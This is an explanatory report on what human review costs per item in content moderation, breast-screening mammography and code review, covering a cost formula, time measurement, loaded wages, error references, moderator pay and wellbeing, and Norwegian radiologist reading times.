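# What human review costs per item in content moderation, radiology and code review

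## What a per-item review cost is made of

In human review, a person checks work one item at a time, before or after an organisation acts on it. People have timed, priced and scored this work in three fields in particular. A content moderator looks at a post that a user has reported or software has flagged, and decides whether it breaks the platform's policies. In breast screening, a radiologist reads mammograms (breast X-rays) from women invited for a routine check and decides whom to call back for further tests. Most organised programmes in Europe have a second radiologist read the same images independently. In code review, an engineer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program, asks questions, suggests corrections and approves the change before it joins the shared code.

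Published figures for the cost of reviewing one item are hard to compare because figures with the same name often include different things.

### The formula

When one reviewer checks an item, the cost is the active review time (the time the reviewer spends looking at the item) multiplied by the loaded wage (what an hour of reviewing costs the employer, including employer charges, overhead and paid idle time). *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), also starts from review time and reviewers' pay. In an invented example, a reviewer spends 3 minutes on an item and an hour of reviewing costs $60, so the check costs $3. A second reviewer who takes the same time would bring the total to $6.

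When two reviewers disagree, someone has to settle the disagreement. ECIBC, the European Commission's initiative on breast cancer, distinguishes arbitration, where a third reader decides, from consensus, where the two readers discuss the case. Here, "arbitration" covers both, since both take more paid time. Some programmes also send cases to a meeting when the two readers agree that something looks abnormal, so the arbitration rate can be higher than the disagreement rate. If 10% of items go to arbitration and each uses $20 of senior staff time, arbitration adds $2 to the average cost per item.

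Then there are false alarms, where reviewers flag an item that was fine. A healthy woman comes back for more images and perhaps a biopsy. A user appeals, and a moderator looks at the post again and restores it. An engineer reworks code that had nothing wrong with it. If reviewers wrongly flag 4% of all items and each false alarm costs $100 to sort out, the average item costs another $4. Put together:

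**C = (n × t × w) + (a × A) + (f × F)**

Here n is the number of reviewers per item, t the active time each spends on it, w the loaded wage, a the share of items that go to arbitration, A the cost of one arbitration, f the share of all items that reviewers flag wrongly, and F the cost of following up one false alarm. In the example, C = 2 × 0.05 hours × $60 + 0.10 × $20 + 0.04 × $100 = $12.

The two initial reviews account for only half of that $12. Dropping the second reviewer saves $3 of reading and $2 of arbitration. But if false alarms then rise from 4% to 6% of items because nobody can overrule the remaining reviewer's hasty flags, the increase adds back $2, and the cost falls only to $9.

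Health economists have used nearly the same formula. In *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011) calculated the cost of two ways of reading mammograms as the cost of the reading plus the recall rate times the cost of an assessment visit. They left out arbitration because centres' policies varied too much to generalise. Their recall term is also broader than f × F because it covers every woman called back, including those who turn out to have cancer. Both choices are defensible, but their figure isn't directly comparable with one that includes arbitration or counts only false alarms.

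The formula does not include misses, so two review processes with the same C can let through very different numbers of them. The cost of a miss falls on the people affected by the harmful post, late diagnosis or bug. TSPA lists the cost of mistakes among the things that moderation teams find hard to work out.

### Measuring the time

The t in the formula is active time. Many published figures are for elapsed time, which runs from submission to decision and may be mostly waiting. In moderation, TSPA separates review time, which a reviewer spends on the decision, from response time, which runs from a user's report to the decision and is usually mostly queuing. A third measure, time to action, starts when the user uploads the post. Moderation teams do not use these names consistently, and TSPA's *Common Types of Data in Trust & Safety* warns that "review time" sometimes includes the queue.

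Code review time is also defined in several ways, some of which are collected in *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022). GitHub, the code-hosting service, measures "turnaround" from the assignment of a reviewer to the completed review. It measures "time to merge" from the first commit on a branch (the first saved piece of the change) to the moment the change joins the main code, which can include much of the time the author spent writing the code. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) uses two separate measures at Meta. TimeInReview covers the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer or being reviewed, but not the time the author spends reworking it. TimeSpent, the only one of these measures that belongs in the formula, is the time reviewers spend on the change's review page.

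Multiplying the reviewer's wage by elapsed time instead of time spent reviewing greatly overstates the cost. If a change waits 24 hours for a 10-minute review, the reviewer's time costs $10 at $60 an hour, but multiplying the wage by the elapsed time gives $1,440. Waiting does have consequences, such as a post staying up or a programmer losing track of a change, but the reviewer's wage is the wrong measure of them.

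The cost per item also depends on which average is used. If nine items take 1 minute each and the tenth takes 31, the median is 1 minute and the mean is 4. The median describes a typical item better, but someone budgeting needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of items gives the total time of 40 minutes.

The mean is also the figure that bad data distort most. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) used logs from Norway's breast screening programme, in which the longest reading lasted 4 hours and 47 minutes. They dropped every reading over 10 minutes, assuming the radiologist had been interrupted or had forgotten to log out. This removed 0.6% of the readings and lowered the mean by about a seventh, but didn't change the median. The assumption is probably right for most of those readings, but timestamps can't distinguish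 a reading interrupted by a phone call from a very hard case, so a cut-off removes both.

Logged times also depend on when the clock starts and stops. In the Norwegian data, it started when the radiologist opened a woman's record and stopped when the radiologist entered a score. Hovda and her co-authors suspected that a good deal of work happened outside those limits, so they rounded their estimates up. They had no log for the visits of recalled women, so they used the times in the breast centres' appointment schedules, which may differ from how long the visits took.

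*Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs* (Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google measures review time from engineers' logged actions in their tools. The system groups actions into one session if they concern the same task on the same day and follow each other within 10 minutes. A session lasts from its first action to its last, so if an engineer reads for 15 minutes without a logged action, the session splits in two and the reading time isn't counted. The researchers checked the logs against diaries that 25 engineers kept for a day. For reviewing, agreement between the logs and the diaries was 0.81 on a scale from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), about the same as for email. The two differed because some tools left no logs and some engineers did several things at once or forgot to write things down.

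When the team in that paper began recording each time an engineer switched to or away from the review window, measurable review activity rose by about 2 hours per engineer per week. This could happen even if the engineers reviewed no more than before. A difference of that size between two companies might therefore come entirely from how they measure review activity.

### Pricing the hour

The loaded wage is pay plus taxes, benefits and overhead. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's rule of thumb, which is that analysts without better data may double the pre-tax wage to cover all three additions. A lawyer's median wage of $74.58 an hour becomes $149.16. Overhead here includes rent, utilities, office supplies and administration.

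The cost per item also depends on how many of the paid hours go into reviewing. Hospital accountants handle this with time-driven activity-based costing, which divides what a person costs in a year by the minutes that person has available for the work. *Costing of HIV services, Uganda and United Republic of Tanzania* illustrates the method with a nurse who earns $20,000 a year and has 100,000 minutes a year for patients. Each minute costs 20 cents, so a five-minute task costs a dollar.

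The cost of staff time then depends on how much of it counts as "available". *Determination of chest x-ray cost using activity based costing approach*, a costing from a Malaysian hospital, timed the tasks with a stopwatch but divided salaries by a full 8 hours a day, 20 days a month, with no deduction for meetings. *From centralized DRG costing to decentralized TDABC*, on Danish hospital accounts, takes a fictional physician who costs 1,000,000 kroner a year for 1,725 working hours and deducts 20% of the hours for meetings and other activities. That leaves 1,380 hours and raises the hourly cost from about 580 kroner to about 725. Hovda and her co-authors made a similar adjustment in days. They assumed that a radiologist has 180 days a year for the work instead of the standard 226, which also raises the cost of a day by about a quarter.

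The $60 an hour in the worked example might therefore start as pay of $24 an hour. Doubling that gives $48, and if reviewers spend 80% of their paid time reviewing, each hour of review costs $60. Pricing the same 3 minutes at bare pay gives $1.20 instead of $3. Counting paid leave twice, once as a benefit and again as lost hours, overstates the cost. Throughput also depends on which hours are counted, since 3 minutes an item means 20 items per hour of reviewing but only 16 per paid hour.

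These are all average costs. The marginal cost, which is the cost of reviewing one more item, can be far lower or far higher. One more post costs a platform almost nothing if a salaried moderator is idle, but if every moderator is busy it lengthens the queue, and enough extra posts mean another hire. Equipment and training widen the gap between average and marginal cost, because the organisation pays for them whether or not the items arrive. Guerriero and her colleagues spread the price of detection software over seven years and then over the women screened each year. They had to calculate this separately for small, medium and large screening units, because the same equipment costs more per woman where fewer women are screened. Marginal cost is the relevant figure for decisions about next week's queue, but it would badly understate the bill when deciding whether to run a review operation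 at all.

### Misses, false alarms and yield

A miss is a faulty or harmful item that a reviewer passes, and a false alarm is a sound item that a reviewer flags. Yield is the number of real faults a review finds, per item or per hour. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 items at the invented cost of $12 each, and 10 are faulty. They find 8 of the 10, miss 2, and wrongly flag 40 sound items. The yield is 8 per 1,000 items, and each fault found has cost $1,500. If only 1 item in 1,000 had been faulty, each fault found by equally skilled reviewers would have cost far more, so yield depends on the share of faulty items as much as on the reviewers' skill.

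The same tally gives several error rates. The reviewers missed 20% of the faulty items, or 0.2% of all items. Their false alarms were 4% of all items but 83% of the items they flagged. Counting every wrong verdict gives an error rate of 4.2%, whereas a reviewer who approved all 1,000 items without looking would have had an error rate of 1%. Moderation teams often report a single combined rate like this. TSPA suggests breaking it down by type of mistake when one type matters much more, and accepting several false alarms for each miss avoided when someone is in imminent physical danger.

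### What counts as an error

This assumes that somebody knows which 10 items were faulty. In practice, people identify them by comparing the verdict with a reference, and the choice of reference can change the error rate tenfold.

Breast screening is the clearest example because the same images can be judged against two references. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next appointment is due. According to *Breast screening*, the English programme's guidance on these cases, screening finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women, and about 3 more have an interval cancer. If every later diagnosis counts as a miss, readers missed 3 of 12 cancers, or a quarter. But the programme also has experienced readers review the earlier mammograms. About 80% of interval cancers are not visible on them, 13% show changes too subtle for most readers to have caught,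 and 7% count as false negatives. By this second reference, readers missed about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women, or roughly 2% of those they could fairly have been expected to see.

The panel's figure depends on its rules. At least two people must look at the old images independently, before they see the ones taken at diagnosis, and a case goes into the worst category only if all of them would have recalled the woman. Any disagreement moves the case to a milder category, which keeps the count low. Hindsight raises it, because the reviewers know that every woman whose images they see had cancer. The guidance includes a warning about this bias in cases where the service had already called the woman back once. The right reference depends on its use. A woman who wants to know how reliable a normal result is needs the first figure, while a manager judging a radiologist needs something closer to the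 second.

Moderation teams usually check their work by having a colleague or specialist review the post again, since no later diagnosis will show whether the decision was right. The correct decision is the one the platform would ideally want, so a policy change can make a right answer wrong. Teams also measure consistency by sending the same post through review more than once. This catches vague rules and uneven training, but not a misunderstanding that the reviewers share.

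Successful appeals are the weakest of these references. People mostly appeal when a moderator has acted against them, so appeals reveal false alarms but hardly any misses, although some platforms let users contest a decision to leave a reported post up. A low overturn rate may mean that moderators are accurate or, as TSPA points out, that users have given up appealing. Platforms also calculate the rate differently. Some divide overturned decisions by all decisions, and others by the number of posts acted on. Both figures are different from the success rate of appeals.

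In code review, the natural reference is a bug that turns up after release. This reference is incomplete because someone has to trigger the bug, report it and trace it to the change that introduced it, and many bugs never get that far. Experimenters can avoid the problem by using code whose defects they already know. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) measures the time to find a defect up to when the participant writes a comment that correctly identifies it, and subtracts breaks from the total review time. Using known defects gives a clean count of finds and misses, but the reviewers know that someone is watching.

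### Where delegation models use these numbers

A delegation model is a formal model of when to hand a task to an AI system and how much of its output people should check. It needs the cost of a check and the probability that the check catches a mistake, both of which this arithmetic produces. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) give verification a cost and a detection function, which is the chance that a given amount of effort finds an AI error. They fill these in from medical data, using clinicians' time per case as the cost and radiologists' diagnoses as the reference. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of verifying rises with slow feedback and scarce expertise while the cost of automating falls. In the Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model, a worker's best choice can switch abruptly from doing the task by hand to delegating it when an input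 crosses a threshold. Near such a threshold, pricing an hour at pay alone or using a miss rate from the wrong reference could reverse which choice is best in the model.

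## Content moderation: time, pay and errors per decision

A post reaches a moderator partway through a longer process. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes that process in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which draws on talks with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit.

When a user uploads a post, software compares it with databases of known banned material and blocks any match. Everything else usually goes live within seconds. A user may then report the post, or a classifier (a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule) may flag it. If that estimate is high enough, the platform may remove the post without human review. Otherwise the post joins a queue, often while users can still see it. Meta moves posts up its queue if they probably break a rule, are spreading fast or could do serious harm. A moderator eventually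 removes the post, leaves it up or passes it to someone more senior. A colleague may recheck the decision for quality control, and the user who posted it can usually appeal, which sends it back for another review. Staff may therefore be paid to review the same post three or more times.

According to TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, outside contractors suit large volumes of routine review, while platforms often use their own employees for high-risk investigations, where items come in tens or hundreds instead of thousands. Contractors and employees have very different pay and workloads.

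Software also makes many of the decisions. TikTok told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a British non-profit newsroom, that automated systems removed 80% of the content that broke its rules (TBIJ, *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal*, 2025). *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written from Meta, describes software as deciding essentially every item within its remit unless the law requires human review or oversight, while people audit samples of its decisions. Most of the figures below come from people who made the first decision themselves. An auditor has to read the same post, probably more slowly.

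### Seconds per item

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. These moderators routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to *Judgement call* (2025), a University of Queensland news release about the study. That leaves about 19 seconds per item without breaks, or 17 with an hour of breaks.

This quota, like most of the other published figures, comes from moderators' recollections. Álvaro, a TikTok moderator in Colombia, described his to reporters for TBIJ's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022). Another Colombian moderator, who worked for a subcontractor of Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance, spoke to Equidem, the labour-rights group that published *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). His account appears in *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business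 (IHRB). Fight the New Drug, an anti-pornography campaign, repeats what a TikTok moderator in Morocco told Business Insider. Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content* relays testimony about Sama, a contractor that used to moderate for Meta in Nairobi. The YouTube figures, from Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day*, are claims by former moderators, some of whom had sued the company.

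All these jobs are outsourced except those on one in-house American team. Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 of its staff in 2020 for *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, and call the platform FanBase to hide its name.

| Site and material | Source | Reported workload | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, mixed | University of Queensland | 1,500 per 8-hour shift | 19 |
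| Colombia, video | TBIJ | 900 a day, 7 hours after breaks | 28 |
| Colombia, images | IHRB | 700–1,000 a shift | 29–41 |
| Morocco, video | Fight the New Drug | 200 an hour, later 360 | 18, later 10 |
| Kenya, mixed | Zeale | 50-second limit per item | up to 50 |
| YouTube | Gizmodo | 100–300 a day | 96–288 |
| US, FanBase user reports | Roberts and colleagues | 500 a week | 288 |

The last column divides working time by items, assuming an eight-hour day or a 40-hour week where the source gives no hours. The result doesn't always match the times the moderators gave. Álvaro had about 15 seconds to view each video, but 900 videos at 15 seconds fill less than four of his seven working hours. The other Colombian moderator gave 7 to 12 seconds per case, which would fill only about two hours of a shift. Perhaps they counted only viewing time, not the time spent loading the next item and choosing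 a policy label. The longer figure is safer for estimating cost because the employer pays for the whole shift. Using 7 seconds when the shift works out to 29 seconds per item would understate the cost by three-quarters.

Moderation quotas don't always allow less time for text than for video. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) assumed that a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds. They started from an earlier report that platform moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day and used the top of that range because tweets are short. The TikTok contractors in Colombia and Morocco demanded faster decisions than that on video. The employer and the kind of case seem to matter at least as much as the format. A FanBase analyst could judge gore in under two seconds, while a discussion of how to handle election misinformation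 took the team an hour or two.

Only one of the available figures is based on recorded review time. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers dislike. Professional reviewers at the advertising technology firm Zefr labelled 1,500 social media videos, watching at most the first 60 seconds of each. Levi and colleagues multiplied the reviewers' total time by their hourly rate to get $974, or 65 cents a video, but report neither the time nor the rate. The reviewers would have spent about two minutes per video if they earned $20 an hour, and nearly four if they earned $10. Both times are several times longer than the TikTok quotas allow, and these reviewers also had to record whether the problem was in the text, the sound or the pictures.

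### Pay

The lowest pay figure is for Ghana, where outsourced Meta moderators earned a base wage of £65 a month, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2025. Meta said it requires its contractors to pay fairly. Nearly all moderators also get bonuses for hitting targets, worth up to a quarter of their total pay.

Other African pay figures are higher. In 2022, the lowest-paid Facebook moderators in Nairobi had their pay raised to about $439 a month after tax, or $2.20 an hour for a nine-hour day (Perrigo, 2022, *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*). Moroccan TikTok moderators said they earned less than $3 an hour (The Daily Beast, *TikTok Moderators in Africa Review Sickening Videos for Under $3 an Hour*). Moderators in Colombia told TBIJ (2025) and Time that they were paid $10 a day.

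A March 2026 article in the British magazine Tribune, reposted on longform.social, compares TikTok moderators' pay in several countries. Moderators in London reported earning about £24,000 a year, and some in Turkey reported £525 a month. Pay in Morocco was estimated at £450 a month, and rates in parts of Africa ranged from £1.40 to £2.50 an hour.

 

American pay is harder to estimate because it covers at least two kinds of job. Tonneau and colleagues assumed $20 an hour, in line with the $18 to $22 minimum that Facebook set for its US moderators in 2019. Later salary surveys put the American average between $19 and $28. But *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of moderators' mental health, found that 58% of 19 US-based moderators earned $90,000 a year or more, which is about $46 an hour or more for their average week of 37.7 hours. The sample was small, and 42% of the moderators worked directly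 for a large technology company.

For other countries, Tonneau and colleagues converted the $20 into local wages of equal purchasing power, which gives $5.88 an hour in Turkey and $4.53 in Egypt. Moderators in Turkey reported earning £525 a month, which is about £3 an hour for a 40-hour week, or $4 at $1.30 to the pound. The conversion may therefore overstate what contractors pay there by about half, though the two figures are some years apart.

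### From pay to cost per decision

The pay and quota figures for Colombia come from one workforce, as do those for Morocco. In Colombia, $10 a day divided by Álvaro's 900 videos gives 1.1 cents per decision. In Morocco, $3 an hour divided by 200 videos an hour gives at most 1.5 cents, and the later quota of 360 lowers that to 0.8 cents. The estimate for Ghana uses Colombia's quota of 900 items a shift. Assuming 22 shifts a month, a monthly base wage of £65 works out at about a third of a penny per decision.

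At the other end, a moderator who earns $90,000 a year and closes FanBase's 500 reports a week costs $3.46 a decision in pay alone. That is about 300 times the Colombian figure, because hourly pay is 32 times higher and each decision takes about ten times longer. The slower team also does a different job, with more context to read and colleagues to consult.

To separate the effect of wages from that of time, suppose a moderator in Nairobi earns $2.20 an hour, one in the United States earns $20, and both take 50 seconds per item. The table adds the other costs one at a time.

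| US cents per decision | Nairobi | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 50 seconds | 3.1 | 27.8 |
| Pay doubled for employer charges and overhead | 6.1 | 55.6 |
| Plus paid breaks | 7.0 | 63.9 |
| Plus training, if moderators stay one year | 8.4 | 76.5 |

The doubling is the US health department's rule of thumb, used here as a rough allowance for the cost of team leaders, offices and software, and it may be inaccurate for Kenya. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of software that softens hateful text, cites a standard recommendation of a 7.5-minute break after 50 minutes of review. On that schedule, moderators review for 87% of their paid time.

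Training at FanBase took 60 days. If new moderators make no decisions in that time, training adds 20% to the cost of each decision for those who leave after one year and 9% for those who leave after two. The one-year stay is an assumption. Ten of the 19 people Roberts and colleagues interviewed had been at FanBase for seven months or less, but the team was growing fast, so this is weak evidence of how soon people leave.

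The Nairobi estimate uses take-home pay, which makes it too low because the employer spends more than that. It also uses the 50-second deadline as the time per decision, which could make it too high because moderators may often finish sooner. Neither column includes rechecks or appeals. If a platform rechecks 5% of decisions at the same price, and 3% lead to an appeal that takes twice as long, the cost rises by 11%. A platform that outsources the work also pays the contractor's profit.

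These additions can change whether review looks affordable. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks a day's tweets by how hateful they look and how much attention they are getting, and people review the highest-ranked tweets first. With three reviewers per tweet, each English tweet costs 60 cents in wages. Cutting users' exposure to hate speech in English by 80% would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, and doing so in all eight languages studied would cost 7.9%. Tonneau and colleagues judged the work affordable because both figures are below the maximum fine under the UK's Online Safety Act, which is 10% of revenue, although the eight-language figure was not significantly below it.

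The costing covers wages only. Doubling it to allow for overhead raises the English figure to 2.6%, still far below the maximum fine, but raises the eight-language total to nearly 16%. Using one reviewer per tweet would bring that total back to about 5%. The simulation assumes that moderators successfully deal with every hateful tweet they review, so the second and third reviewers, who in practice would be there to catch mistakes, add to the cost without preventing any more exposure.

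### How often moderators are wrong

Employers set accuracy targets alongside the quotas. Moderators in India had to reach 95%, according to NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*. The Moroccan target was also 95%, and the former YouTube moderators described an expected error rate of 2% to 5%. At 1,500 items a shift, a 5% error rate means 75 wrong decisions per moderator. These are targets, and actual error rates may differ. In Morocco, the score depended on how closely a moderator's tags matched those of senior colleagues who had watched the same videos, so a mistake that both made counted as correct.

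Levi and colleagues reported that Zefr's reviewers were right 98% of the time when they called a video risky, and that they found 97% of the risky videos. These rates come from a senior colleague's check of a sample of finished reviews. People who check a finished answer may lean towards agreeing with it, which would make the reviewers look more accurate than they were.

Six AI models also reviewed the same videos. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now at least a generation old, found 98% of the risky videos, but only 84% of the videos it flagged were risky. Over all 1,500 videos, that is about 16 misses and 154 false alarms, against roughly 25 misses and 16 false alarms for the human reviewers. The model cost $56 and the reviewers $974. The reviewers therefore cost an extra $918, or nearly $7 for each false alarm they avoided, and missed a few more risky videos. Whether that is worth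 paying depends on the consequences of a false alarm. An advertiser who loses one suitable video can use another, but wrongly removing a post may lead to an appeal.

More than half of the videos in this test were risky. The share would be much smaller on an ordinary platform, so a model that flagged safe videos at the same rate would raise many more false alarms for each real problem it found.

Moderators also disagree, more on some rules than on others. Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.50 for hate speech, 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams.

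Counts from a subset of 80,000 tweets illustrate what a low kappa means for a single decision. At least one annotator flagged 955 tweets as scams, but only 148 got a second flag and only 34 got all three. Of the scam flags, 71% were on tweets that neither of the other two annotators flagged, compared with 19% for adult content. Removing posts on the basis of one person's flag would therefore be much more reliable for adult content than for scams. The gap would probably narrow in a real queue, where software has already picked out suspicious posts and fewer of the flags would be stray ones.

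Quotas can make some errors more likely than others. Chatterjee watched moderators work over screen-sharing and saw them take the quick items first and leave complicated ones waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and demoting it (making it less visible) took four, so moderators tended to remove posts they could have demoted. One said they would never recommend demotion because of the time it took. According to the University of Queensland, harmful posts stay up and harmless ones come down as a result. Sixteen interviews can't show how often this happens, but they give a reason to doubt that a faster quota makes each correct decision cheaper.

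A platform's overall miss rate can include posts that moderators never saw, so it differs from the moderators' own miss rate. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online after five months, but outsiders can't tell which of those tweets, if any, a moderator had reviewed.

### Why appeal reversals are not an error rate

Platforms publish the number of removals that they reverse on appeal, but dividing this by all removals gives the error rate only if every removal that nobody appealed was correct. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal against 100,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 20,000. The error rate is then 2% under that assumption, but 20% if the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Nobody can tell from the appeal figures which is closer, because users choose whether to appeal and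 their reasons may have little to do with whether the platform was right.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that reversals are still useful as a minimum count of wrongful removals, because each genuine reversal is a removal that the platform itself admits was wrong. When fewer people appeal, or when appeals are late or wrongly rejected, the count falls further below the true figure but is still a valid minimum.

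In one example, a platform has promised that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%, which shows that it has broken its promise without anyone having to sample decisions. Some reversals might not be admissions of error, but the promise is still broken unless these make up more than about 36% of reversals, because the remaining 64% is about 30,000, the most wrong removals the promise allows. A reversal rate below 3% would not have shown whether the platform kept its promise, because the removals that nobody appealed could contain any number of mistakes.

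The argument holds only if the second reviewer judges the same post, with the same evidence, under the same rules. A platform may restore a post because its policy has changed, because the user has supplied new context or as a goodwill gesture. TSPA gives the example of a platform that correctly acts against an account a hacker used to break the rules, then returns it to its owner. The dates must also match. If a platform divides July's reversals by July's removals, some of the reversals are of posts removed in June, and the result may not be a true minimum.

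Misses can be counted in a similar way. A miss is confirmed when a moderator leaves a post up and the platform later removes it after a user's report, on the same evidence and under the same rules. This count is also a minimum, and it can be very low for content that nobody reports.

The EU's Digital Services Act has made more of this information public by requiring platforms to publish an indicator of their accuracy and explain how they calculated it. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define accuracy or require platforms to set a target in advance. A platform that calculated accuracy from the outcome of complaints would be reporting a minimum error rate as if it were the actual rate.

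Since July 2025 the European Commission has also required a common template for the reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first batch, in which eight large platforms covered the second half of 2025. It compares the reports with 630 million records the platforms had sent to a public database of moderation decisions. Every platform had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some gave information in their reports that conflicted with their records in the database.

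Earlier researchers found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but listed the corresponding actions in the database as not fully automated. This makes costs hard to estimate, because nobody can calculate moderators' workload without knowing how many decisions people made. Tonneau and colleagues had a related problem when they estimated how many Twitter moderators worked on hate speech. They multiplied headcounts from a 2023 report by 31%, the share of manual decisions about hate speech in a 2024 report, but could not check whether the share had been the same a year earlier.

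Estimating the actual error rate takes a random sample, which is fairly cheap. If three people each review 1,000 removals at the American cost of 76.5 cents per review, the total is about $2,300. That sample is large enough to estimate an error rate of around 3% to within about one percentage point. Agarwal and colleagues warn that results don't carry over from one policy, language or market to another, so a platform that wanted the same precision for ten policies in 20 languages would need 200 samples, at a cost of about $460,000. Expert auditors would cost more. Even a larger sample wouldn't reveal errors that moderators and auditors both miss because they misread the rules in the same way.

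### Harm to moderators

Moderation can harm the people who do it. The 19 Americans in *I've Seen Enough* spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images, and 17 of them handled material showing child abuse. TBIJ reports that former Sama moderators who had worked for Meta in Kenya have been diagnosed with work-related post-traumatic stress disorder. Sama has called the allegations about its working conditions "disappointing and inaccurate".

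It is uncertain how common such harm is. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* and found no scientific study that had measured the prevalence of PTSD among moderators. For people exposed to others' trauma in general, they cite a figure of 3.6% meeting the full criteria for PTSD in a 12-month period. They also warn that moderators who talk to journalists may have more symptoms than those who don't. The same caution applies to a 2025 Equidem survey, described in Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, which recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm, including anxiety, depression and PTSD, among 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. A count of incidents in a group like this can't be turned into a rate for moderators as a whole.

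A 2020 legal settlement gives a rough price for moderators' illness. Facebook agreed to pay $52 million in a case that covered more than 11,000 moderators, or about $4,700 each. A moderator who handles 700 items a day for 240 days makes 168,000 decisions a year, so the settlement adds about 3 cents to each decision if it covers one year's work, and less if it covers several. Facebook agreed to this amount to end a lawsuit, and the illness may have cost the people who had it much more.

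Counsellors' wages add little to the wage bill at the staffing levels on record. Steiger and colleagues mention a site in Austin, Texas, with five counsellors for 450 moderators. Even if each counsellor earned twice a moderator's pay, the five would add only about 2% to the moderators' wage bill. The moderators' own time can cost more, since an hour a week with a counsellor is 2.5% of a 40-hour week. TikTok moderators at the contractor Telus in Turkey told TBIJ they had to use their wellness breaks to see the in-house psychologist. Telus said it offers unlimited wellness breaks.

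Software that protects moderators can also slow them down. In the *HateBuffer* experiment, people who reviewed softened versions of hateful posts took longer to finish, so a platform that adopted such a tool would pay more per decision. Participants' measured fatigue stayed about the same, although their comments suggested that the tool could help their well-being.

Moderators may also bear the cost of idle time. Former moderators in Nairobi told reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) that they had been "on the bench", on call without pay, sometimes for months. Paying them for this time would raise the recorded cost per decision, because their employer would have to spread those wages over the decisions they made when busy.

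## Breast screening: what one reading of a mammogram costs

Most of the evidence on how fast moderators work comes from quotas and recollections. Breast screening has better evidence, because some programmes log reading times. In Norway's logs, a typical reading takes well under a minute. But published prices for one reading range from about £1 to £25, and reading speed explains only a small part of the difference.

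### Two readings and a tie-break

Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. Two radiologists read each woman's images, each without knowing the other's conclusion, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*. Each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (strong suspicion). A score of 2 or more from either sends the case to a consensus meeting, where two or sometimes three radiologists decide whether to recall the woman. In 2024, for every 1,000 women screened, radiologists discussed 72, recalled 32 and found cancer in about 6.

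England invites women every three years, from 50 up to their 71st birthday, and handles disagreements between readers differently. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), a study of English reading records, describes the rules. If only one reader wants to recall a woman, a third reader or a group decides, depending on the screening unit. If both do, she comes back for tests, though some units arbitrate these cases too. In many units the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, so the two readings aren't always independent. About two in five of the English readers were radiographers with extra training, who earn much less than radiologists.

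The share of cases that go to arbitration therefore depends partly on local rules. It was 7.2% in Norway and 3.9% in the Swedish trial that supplied data for one of the cost estimates below.

### What the Norwegian logs recorded

Hovda and colleagues analysed reading times for 2024 from 15 of Norway's 16 breast centres. After they excluded readings longer than 10 minutes, the remaining 438,484 took a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41 seconds.

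They then rounded the time up to 1 minute, which several radiologists told them was reasonable. An older edition of the European screening guidelines also recommended a pace of 60 examinations an hour. They allowed 5 minutes per case for consensus meetings, although measured discussions averaged 2 minutes 12 seconds. With an average of 2.5 radiologists taking part, that comes to 12.5 minutes of staff time. They allowed one hour of one radiologist's time to assess each recalled woman.

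On these assumptions, screening takes an average of just under 5 minutes of radiologists' time per woman. The two readings together take 2 minutes, consensus takes 0.9 and assessment takes 1.9. The consensus and assessment figures are averages over all women screened, the great majority of whom need neither.

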